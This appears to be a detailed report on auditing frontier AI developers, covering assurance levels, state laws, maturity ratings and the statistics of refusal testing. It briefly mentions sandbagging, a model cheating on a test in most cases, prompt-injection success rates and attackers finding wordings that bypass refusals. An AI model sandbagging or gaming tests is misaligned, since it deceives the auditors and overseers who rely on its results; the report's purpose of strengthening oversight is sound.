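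An audit at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take skill to bring out and differences between what the documents describe and what staff do. Because the auditor largely takes the company's word, it will also miss deliberate concealment. One small team can do the work, and the rules on its independence are light. The paper's sample conclusion is that the auditor found no evidence of a danger in three weeks of testing, the same negative form that accountants use for limited assurance. The paper concedes that some other fields would not call this an audit. One of the first examples it lists is a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

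An AAL-2 auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She gets samples of training and test logs, records of how the developer used its computing power, and the full safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. She repeats some of the developer's tests to check the results. She looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers are getting the model she audited. She compares release checklists and decision records with the developer's policies, and asks staff in several departments how the developer really makes decisions.

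An AAL-2 audit should reveal negligence and test results that the developer has picked to look good. But the auditor still assumes that the areas she samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her, so she could miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up. Under the proposal, accredited organisations would do this work, with limits on how much of their income comes from one client and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer. The accreditation programme did not exist when AAL-2 was proposed and would need to be created.

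An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company for several years. The auditors can examine any system or decision, interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety as they are written. They review major training runs and releases as they happen. They also compare the company's total computing power with the amount its declared projects used, since a large undeclared training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Together these methods should catch most concealment, but they could still fail if someone tampered with the monitoring or the hardware, or if several parties colluded. An oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the developer must pay the auditors. Even so, by the framework's own account, a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

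AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic. It is modelled on arms control and assumes a rich and determined developer that will use every opportunity to cheat. One intended use is verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They also rely on hardware attestation, in which chips produce evidence of what they are running. This should expose even fairly small hidden training runs, but not cheating that uses an entirely new method or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Governments would probably have to take part.

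Security engineers already use the abbreviation AAL for Authenticator Assurance Levels, which grade how strongly a system checks who is logging in. An auditor working on Claim C may therefore encounter both uses of the abbreviation.

### Levels for the three claims

| Claim | Who relies on it | Cost of a wrong conclusion | Main suspicion | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusals | Governments, insurers, the public | The model may help someone kill many people | The auditor tested a stricter model than customers use | AAL-2 now, AAL-3 once it is feasible |
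| B: approvals | The board, regulators | An insider may copy the weights | Staff were careless or left grants out of the records | AAL-2, with every recorded grant checked |
| C: weight store | The board, customers, perhaps foreign governments | An outsider may steal the weights | Someone forgot or hid a route into the store | AAL-2, or AAL-4 for a rival government |

These choices require judgement. Claim A is set above AAL-1 because the developer could easily give the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells, and audits check for that only at AAL-2 and above.

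Ordinary AAL-2 sampling is too weak for Claim B because a sample could easily miss the one grant that matters. Checking all 400 grants at 15 minutes each would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, which is feasible at AAL-2. But this would cover only the grants in the records, and an auditor who suspects that staff left some out needs the wider powers of AAL-3.

The right level for Claim C depends on who needs the assurance. A customer who wants to know whether the developer is careful can probably accept AAL-2. A rival government worried about secret copies of the weights would need AAL-4, which nobody could provide when the levels were proposed.

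### Problems with a single number

Each AAL combines a level of access, a duration, a set of methods and a degree of independence, and real audits will not always match a single level on all four. For example, a foundation might fund a three-week audit with full access to the weights, which would combine the access and independence of AAL-3 with the duration of AAL-1. Calling that audit AAL-1 would be cautious, but it would hide the most useful fact about it, which is how much access and independence the auditors had. The AALs have no equivalent of the plus sign in EAL4+, which shows that a Common Criteria evaluation included requirements beyond those of EAL4.

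Brundage and co-authors call their descriptions of the assurance levels "preliminary sketches" and want further work to specify them more rigorously. They also want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions and reasoning alongside the level. That would help careful readers, but not buyers who look only at the level.

Independence seems the hardest part of the bundle to defend. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the developer's word for most things, yet she faces the lightest rules on conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. They point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Brundage and co-authors share the worry and want the field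 to move away from payment by the audited company. Under limits used elsewhere, income from one client becomes a concern at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they note that a specialist firm could hardly stay below that with so few frontier developers to audit.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that doesn't use a single grade. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, interview questions for each group involved, and a maturity matrix. A reader can see where a company is strong or weak, but comparing two companies takes longer. According to the paper, few existing frameworks come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice, a criticism that also applies to the AALs.

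The invented developer also shows why one company may need several levels at once. The paper accepts that the right level depends on the context and allows audits of single components, but it opposes letting a conclusion about a component stand alone, because of abstraction errors. This seems right, but it has a drawback. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting AI agents, adds sources of variation that affect the result. "It's a mess," she says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If so, an AAL-3 auditor may avoid misleading conclusions about parts of the company but reach a less precise one about the whole. It would be sensible to give each of Claims A to C its own level and add a separate, more tentative judgement on the company.

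A deeper audit is also of little use without definite criteria to check against. Shea Brown, who works for an audit firm, makes a similar point about AI assurance by asking for "the right content" in the full title of *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026). NTIA also points out that audits need criteria for the work and for the auditors. Brundage and co-authors agree that frontier AI has no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria, and recommend developing one. Until then, two AAL-2 audits may hold two developers to quite different standards.

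The January 2026 paper that proposed the scale called AAL-3 "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible", and asked for research and trial audits of both. Price looks like the smaller obstacle, since even $5 million a year would be well under 1% of the hypothetical developer's income. Giving outsiders the information they need without exposing valuable secrets is harder, and AAL-3 also needs an oversight body and funding from someone other than the developer. A level that no one can reach yet can still be useful, because it shows buyers and governments what an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit leaves unchecked. But a legislature would do harm by requiring that level before anyone could deliver it.

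### What laws and agreements require

Legislatures have not yet come close to requiring that much. The strictest American requirement is in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, this is the first such mandate in the country. The Act applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it counts them as large if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The invented developer would meet the revenue threshold.

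Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and how it responds. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, committing certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework also has to cover the security of unreleased weights, so an Illinois audit could touch on all three claims.

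National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the auditors check whether the developer follows its framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report. Published summaries of the Act mention rules on the auditors' access but no assurance level, so a developer could probably choose between something close to AAL-1 and something much deeper. The developer also writes the framework it is audited against, within the topics the Act lists. A thorough audit against an undemanding framework would repeat the mistake people made with Windows 2000.

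There may not be enough auditors either. In the *Chicago Tribune* column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complained that the Act relies on "a profession that does not exist", in the words of the summary above the column. The wait until 2028 gives firms some time to train people.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a late October 2026 overview by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes two new California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither law appears to set an assurance level, though the working groups could adopt one. Virginia has told a legislative commission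 to study how to license auditors, which may lead to a bill in early 2027.

In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Koivula and Tlaie reported in July 2025 that the code lists situations that require independent assessment. Brundage and co-authors had not yet published the AALs, so the code could not have used them. An auditor working under the code therefore has to work out for herself which level corresponds to its requirements.

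Federal law does not yet require frontier developers to accept audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) includes federal bills among current American proposals. Congress was unlikely to legislate soon, according to Mondaq's July article *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The article also reports that the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models by executive order and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

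The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The "or" makes this commitment loose, since an evaluator might spend a week testing one model and never ask who can copy its weights. NPR reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules to work under and much less power than the companies they assess. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance services, also sees a giant loophole in the deal. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. Brundage and co-authors had already proposed a body to do that, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

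## Fitting the audit to the developer's organisational maturity

An auditor and a developer may agree on an assurance level and then discover that the audit needs records nobody kept. This risk depends on the developer's organisational maturity, which is how far it defines, follows, records and checks its safety practices. Maturity describes the developer rather than the audit, but it is easy to confuse with the assurance level because both are short numbered scales on which a higher number sounds better. An auditor can examine a developer of any maturity, either briefly or in depth.

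The level of assurance should depend on the risk. If someone could use the hypothetical developer's model to kill many people, governments and insurers need the same confidence in Claim A whether the developer keeps excellent records or none. The developer's maturity determines which evidence already exists and how much work it will take to gather the rest. Checking the 400 grants of access to the model weights takes about 100 hours if each approval is on file. If managers gave their approval in conversations and chat messages, and the auditor needed two hours to reconstruct each one, the same check would take 800 hours, or twenty working weeks for one person.

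Matching the audit level to the developer's maturity, so that a young company gets a light audit it can cope with, would give developers a reason to keep poor records. The companies most likely to have lost track of something would also get the least scrutiny. It is more reasonable to give a young developer extra time, or to audit fewer claims at first. If the evidence for the required level doesn't exist, the auditor should report that she could not reach that level rather than do a lighter audit under the same name.

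### Two scales with "maturity" in their names

The best-known maturity scale is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). It grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to judge software contractors before hiring them. The last column of the table applies its five levels to Claim B.

| CMMI level | How the organisation works | How the invented developer might approve access to weights |
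|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | People improvise | An engineer asks a colleague, who lets her in |
| 2, Managed | Each project plans and tracks its own work | The flagship team keeps a list of approvals, and other teams have their own habits |
| 3, Defined | Projects adapt one standard process | The whole company uses the same form and the same approvers |
| 4, Quantitatively managed | Managers measure the process and control it with statistics | Managers track the share of grants without approval and investigate when it rises |
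| 5, Optimizing | Managers use the measurements to keep improving the process | Managers learn that most lapses involve temporary access, and make it expire automatically |

A CMMI level applies only to the part of the organisation that the appraisers examined. It is also a better measure of consistency than of good judgement. For example, a developer could have a standard, carefully measured process in which managers approve every request within a minute, too quickly to consider it properly.

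The first version of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) graded suppliers partly on the maturity of their processes. The Pentagon dropped that element when it redesigned the scheme in 2021, but kept the name. The three remaining levels differ in what the supplier must do to protect information and in who checks compliance.

| CMMC level | Information the supplier handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the supplier |
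|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | 110 | The supplier itself or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information that skilled state hackers are likely to want | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years, once an outside assessor has confirmed Level 2 |

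The Pentagon chooses the level for each contract based on the information involved, so a disorganised supplier does not get an easier assessment. It began phasing the scheme into contracts in November 2025. Frontier developers could face a similar arrangement for Claim C. Self-assessment may be enough for weights that nobody would try to steal, but if a developer's weights interest foreign intelligence services, an outside assessor should also check its security.

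### Three illustrative developers

The following three cases are illustrative versions of the invented developer. All three have the same model and the same three claims, and all need an audit at AAL-2.

Suppose a developer has few written procedures. Managers approve access in chat messages, and nobody has written down which requests the model should refuse. The auditor can still test the model, because its answers do not depend on the company's records. But she has to define what counts as a dangerous request, build the test set, write the grading rules and work out which version customers are using. She should get the developer to accept the definition before testing starts, or it may dispute the definition after seeing the results. Her conclusion on Claim A then covers that version of the model under that definition.

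Claim B is harder to support because it says that managers approved grants "as policy requires", and there is no policy. The auditor can list everyone who has access now and ask managers whether they intended it, but interviews are a poor replacement for records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a housing agency's AI project that had passed through three successive teams, where one of the tool's users found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. The auditor can report at most that the developer has no process that could make Claim B true. For Claim C, she can read the weight store's current settings and draw up an approved list with the managers. That would show who has access today, but not who had it last month. The developer would probably do best to write a policy, start keeping logs and invite her back in six months.

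**A published safety framework but patchy records.** The framework gives the auditor something to compare with what staff do. She can repeat some of the developer's own refusal tests, check release decisions against its promises and look for an approval behind each grant. Suppose that 340 of the 400 grants have a valid approval on file and 60 have nothing. Any of the 60 may lack approval or only the paperwork, so the share of properly approved grants is between 85% and 100%. If a search of old messages confirms another 45, the range narrows:

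385 ÷ 400 = 96.25%, so between 96.25% and 100%

Claim B covers every grant, so she still cannot confirm it. She can report how many grants have proof and describe the 15 that do not. If those 15 are scattered over a year, they suggest carelessness, but a board would worry much more if one manager had made them all in one week.

Gaps in the test records also make Claim A take more work to audit. If the developer cannot show which version of the model it tested, or which filters were on, its results are of little use and the auditor has to rerun the tests.

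**Internal audit and measured controls.** Every night, a program compares the access log with the list of approvals, and the developer's own auditors check that the program works. The outside auditor can now use all the methods available at AAL-2, including those that need months of logs, and can rely on some of the internal auditors' work after repeating part of it. She still has to write test requests that the developer has never seen and check for herself that the log is complete, because a log that misses one route into the weight store will show perfect compliance.

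If those checks succeed, she can reach a positive conclusion on Claims B and C for a whole year, not only for the day of her visit. Good records help less with Claim A, because they can show that customers use the model she tested, but she still has to measure the refusal rate by testing. Maturity also doesn't make a developer honest, and a well-organised company that wanted to deceive her could produce much more convincing false records than a chaotic one.

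### Internal audit at a frontier developer

An internal audit team belongs to the company but reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence, as of the end of 2025, that any assurance covered developers' company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. One reason to fill that gap is that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management.

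The study divides the work into three layers:

| Layer | What the internal auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusals, safety classifiers, tests for dangerous abilities (Claim A) | Quickly, as people find new ways around the safeguards | High |
| System | Access to weights, logging, monitoring, incident response (Claims B and C) | More slowly | Medium |
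| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and what the board hears about risks | Slowest | Low |

Auditors choose what to examine by starting from a risk. For example, they might trace how a criminal could use the model for a catastrophic cyberattack, find the controls that should stop the attack at each step and prioritise those with the most remaining risk. In the study's sample plan, reviewing the tests for hacking ability takes 100 days, reviewing the safety classifiers another 100 and reviewing incident response 80, which is more work than a developer could do with one part-time employee.

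It is harder to settle how often to repeat each review. Companies in most industries review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual reviews. They recommend annual reviews as a baseline, which suits governance best, and more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, especially after serious incidents. After an unexpected event, a rapid review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously on access controls and logs, which would suit Claim C well, but someone has to audit the checking software.

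A developer also has to decide who does the work. Its own employees know the systems and can see secrets without those secrets leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to be given sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists. They give the example of Monzo, a British bank that outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A young AI developer could follow the same path, though a leak of model weights might do far more damage than a leak from a young bank.

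The study sorts the information that auditors need into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as written procedures and system documentation
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, test results and the weights themselves

An auditor who sees only the first two kinds of evidence can judge whether the developer has designed a control sensibly, but not whether it works. If the developer withholds technical evidence even under secure conditions, the auditor should give only limited assurance and explain why. The same applies to an external auditor. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

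These designs come mostly from banking and other established industries, and the study does not report any frontier developer trying them as a whole. Their weakest point is probably the board. An internal audit team that reports to a board is only as independent as that board, and the board may not be very independent if a powerful founder runs the company.

### A prototype for rating maturity

Before quoting a price, an outside auditor needs some way to find out how mature a developer is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a prototype. It works as follows:

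1. The assessor identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities that the system affects.
2. She fills in a responsibility matrix, a table of how involved each role is at each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether AI is useful to monitoring it in service.
3. She interviews the people, concentrating on the stages where each had most responsibility, and collects data, code, models and documents.
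4. She scores the system on a maturity matrix from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading).
5. She converts the scores into a rating and recommends what the organisation should do to reach the next score.

The maturity matrix has 41 rows in five groups of stages. Each row gets one score for the process people followed and another for the outcome, making 82 in all. In the row on planning for harm, the outcome score is 1 if the team has no system for responding when the model causes harm. It is 2 if the team could return to an earlier version but may never have tested this. A score of 3 requires a tested procedure, assigned roles and automatic alerts, and a 4 also requires real-time monitoring and logs of incidents and decisions.

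The final ratings also run from 1 to 4, but the numbers mean something else. A rating of 1 means that the assessor did not get enough access, 2 that the system falls short of baseline expectations, 3 that it meets the baseline but not best practice, and 4 that it meets best practice. If she can score every row, the rule for each group of stages depends on its lowest score:

- A lowest score of 1 gives a rating of 2.
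- A lowest score of 2 gives a rating of 3.
- A lowest score of 3 or 4 gives a rating of 4.

The overall rating equals the lowest rating of any group. Suppose the invented developer gets these results:

| Stages | Lowest score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem formulation | 3 | 4 |
| Data collection and processing | 2 | 3 |
| Statistical modelling | 3 | 4 |
| Testing and validation | 3 | 4 |
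| Deployment and monitoring | 1 | 2 |

The overall rating is 2. One low score, perhaps for never recording deployment decisions, is enough to cause this even if the other 81 scores are good. If the developer also refused to show its data records, the overall rating would fall to 1.

Letting the worst result set the overall rating is defensible. Excellent data collection does not help if nobody can switch off a harmful model, and an average would hide that. But the rule also lets poor documentation lower the rating as much as a missing emergency plan. A developer that fixed nine out of ten lagging rows would still get a 2, so only the individual scores, which the report template prints, would show its progress. A 1 describes the assessor's access while 2 to 4 describe the system, so the rating also puts the audit and the developer on one scale. At least a developer gains nothing by hiding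 bad records, because refusing access gives the lowest rating.

The researchers tried the prototype on the housing agency's tool and on a large company's tool for tagging business documents. They interviewed eleven people across the two projects and then asked six experts for their opinions. The interviews uncovered problems with the document tool, which the company never deployed. Managers had started it partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and its designers had not consulted the intended users properly.

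These trials only weakly support using the prototype on a frontier developer. The researchers did not collect data, models or test results from either project, so on a strict reading of their own rule, neither system could have scored above 1 for access. One expert found the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

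### Published ratings of developers

Outsiders also rate developers without visiting them. The fullest example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The experts chose how to weigh 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the US scale, where an A is 4.0. The middle columns below show the two areas closest to organisational maturity.

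| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
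| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey rank above the four that did not. Companies with better practices may be more willing to talk about them, but their answers also gave the experts more to credit. Companies earn credit on one indicator for taking part in the survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Mistral, which publishes models for anyone to download and modify, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

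Small differences between the Future of Life Institute's grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute's broader findings are more useful to an auditor. It reports that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause. An auditor checking compliance with a framework needs to record the version used, because a developer can comply by loosening the text.

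SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only developers' risk management. It compares published frameworks and similar documents with criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. The institute's index assesses safety frameworks under almost the same four headings, so any agreement between the two ratings means less than it would if they were based on different ideas of good practice.

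Neither organisation audits the companies' internal records. Their ratings can help an auditor guess which kind of developer she is about to visit, but a company may have good procedures that it has never published, or may publish procedures that its staff ignore.

### Orderly companies that failed

The main objection to this focus on process is that orderly companies still fail, and Gomez and colleagues give two examples. Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and written incident-handling policies in 2017, but attackers exploited known software flaws it had left unpatched. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

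If every failure counts as proof of immaturity, a maturity rating can never turn out to be wrong. This is the problem with saying that neither company was really mature because staff did not do what the documents required, even though that fits the definition of maturity.

A better reply is that good process lets an auditor check safety claims, even if it does not make a system safe. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Without a record of which weights the developer tested, that result may come from a model no customer uses. If the developer kept a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code that changes when the file changes) of the tested weights, the auditor can compare it with the fingerprint of the deployed weights to check that the two sets of weights are the same. The objection is weaker still for Claims B and C, which are largely about whether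 the company's controls work.

The objection holds against anyone who treats a maturity rating as evidence for Claim A. Models from one company can behave very differently, as results from the testing company Gray Swan suggest. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted malicious instructions hidden in its reading material better than any other model, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. In a separate test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a good score in 62.8% of cases. The two tests measure different things, but nobody could have predicted either result from Google DeepMind's C grade.

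## Testing the model's behaviour

An auditor can measure the refusal rate in Claim A in six steps:

1. Define the class of dangerous request and what counts as a failure to refuse.
2. Fix the version of the model and the safeguards around it.
3. Draw the test requests.
4. Elicit the behaviour, which means making a serious effort to bring it out.
5. Score the answers.
6. State the bound, which is the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible.

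### Requests, failures and versions

The definition of the class needs examples on both sides of the line and a rule for borderline cases. The class should include disguised requests and requests spread over several messages, because people who want dangerous help will try both. Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, often treat these separately. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless answers to single dangerous messages, but says that in some longer conversations about harm reduction the answers were more detailed than desirable.

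Before testing, the auditor also has to decide how to score partial answers. She should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests too, since a model that refused everything would satisfy Claim A but be useless.

Fixing the version means recording the model's safeguards and settings as well as its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two configurations. Fable, the general-use configuration, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal rate measured on Fable would not apply to Mythos. Safeguards can also hide a change in the underlying model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests without safeguards, but about the same with them. Checking that customers get the version the auditor tested is a separate task.

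The test requests should be a random sample from the class, and the developer should not have seen them before. Suppose the class has four parts: plain requests, reworded ones, disguised ones and long conversations. If the auditor draws 750 of each and sees no failures, she can make a strong claim about that mixture but a much weaker one about disguised requests alone, because only 750 of her 3,000 results involve them.

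### Three thousand attempts without a failure

Suppose that the model fails on a share *p* of the requests in the class. If the auditor draws *n* requests independently, the chance that the model refuses them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, she needs enough requests that a clean run would happen only 5% of the time at that rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

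*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, or *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Claim A allows a failure rate of 0.1%, so the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even with no failures, the 750 disguised requests would support only an upper limit of 0.4%. Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound from learning assurance, would give a limit of 2.2% for 3,000 attempts without a failure, because it does not account for failures being rare.

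The 95% means that if an auditor ran this test on many models that fail at least once in 1,000 requests, she would wrongly pass at most one in twenty of them.

If she wants to allow one failure, she has to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For *p* = 0.001 this takes about 4,750 attempts. Allowing failures makes the test longer but less likely to reject a good model, as the last two columns of the table show.

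| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the model fails once in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

A model with half the failure rate that Claim A allows would therefore fail the shortest test almost four times in five. The auditor has to choose a row before she starts testing. If she plans 3,000 attempts but extends the test to 4,750 after seeing one failure, the chance of passing a model that fails exactly once in 1,000 attempts rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

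The attempts also have to be independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but reveals little about the thousands of other questions in the class.

Grading errors weaken the bound too. Auditors often use another language model as a judge, since reading thousands of answers is slow. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, 3,000 attempts with none flagged support an upper limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the auditor needs 3,750 attempts to restore the lower figure. False alarms are easier to handle, because a person can read every answer that the judge flags.

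Published figures suggest that 99.9% is a demanding target. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless answers to 99.78% of requests that broke the company's rules, or about two failures per 1,000. An unofficial summary of a later system card, hugobowne's *Section 8*, gives 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 22 failures per 1,000. The two system cards did not use identical tests, so the figures do not show which model is safer.

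### Users who keep trying

Even if Claim A is true, a failure rate of 0.1% can produce about 1,000 dangerous answers for every million requests in the class. The danger also depends on who sends the requests. A user who repeats an attempt with a 0.1% chance of success has a 63% chance of getting an answer within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. The auditor needs the same number of clean attempts, 3,000, to support the claim as a patient attacker needs for a 95% chance of success, unless the developer notices the attacker and closes the account.

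Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeating a request. They gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first generated one answer to each request, using the most likely next word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request with normal randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
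|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers, and even rare errors add up over 10,000 tries. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would by itself put 63% of requests in the last column. This judge was probably usually better than that, since the figure for Olmo is much lower, but the high figures may still be somewhat inflated. The models tested are also far smaller than a frontier developer's flagship model.

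Rewording a request can help an attacker even more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without asking it to evade the safeguards. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer the original harmfully less than once in a million tries, but the most effective paraphrase got a harmful answer 19% of the time.

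Like the bound from learning assurance, the auditor's bound covers random requests but not deliberately chosen ones. If one wording in a million always works, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it, but every attacker can use it once somebody posts it online.

An audit of Claim A therefore needs a deliberate search for weak points as well as a random sample. The auditor should report the two separately, because the search can show that a weakness exists but not how often the model fails. If skilled testers find three ways past the refusals in 200 hours, a reader learns roughly how hard the safeguards are to beat. Averaging those successes into the sample of 3,000 would produce a number with no clear meaning.

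### The limits of testing for rare failures

One failure in 1,000 is a modest target. A government might want one in a million for requests about biological weapons. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 million attempts without a failure, and demonstrating one in a billion takes 3 billion. Engineers who build aircraft and railway systems faced the same problem decades ago.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time.

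A language model is closer to that exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Grading then becomes the bottleneck. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program. At one minute per answer, one person would need 50 hours to grade 3,000 answers and 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to grade 3 million.

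Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a spell of perfect working says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, 1,000 hours without a failure imply only an even chance of another 1,000. By the same formula, a model that has refused 3,000 attempts in a row has an even chance of refusing the next 3,000, and about a 0.3% chance of refusing the next million. This starting point is harsh, and an observer with good reasons to trust the program could expect better. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that to claim very high reliability after a short test, she would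 have to believe in nearly that level of reliability before the test began.

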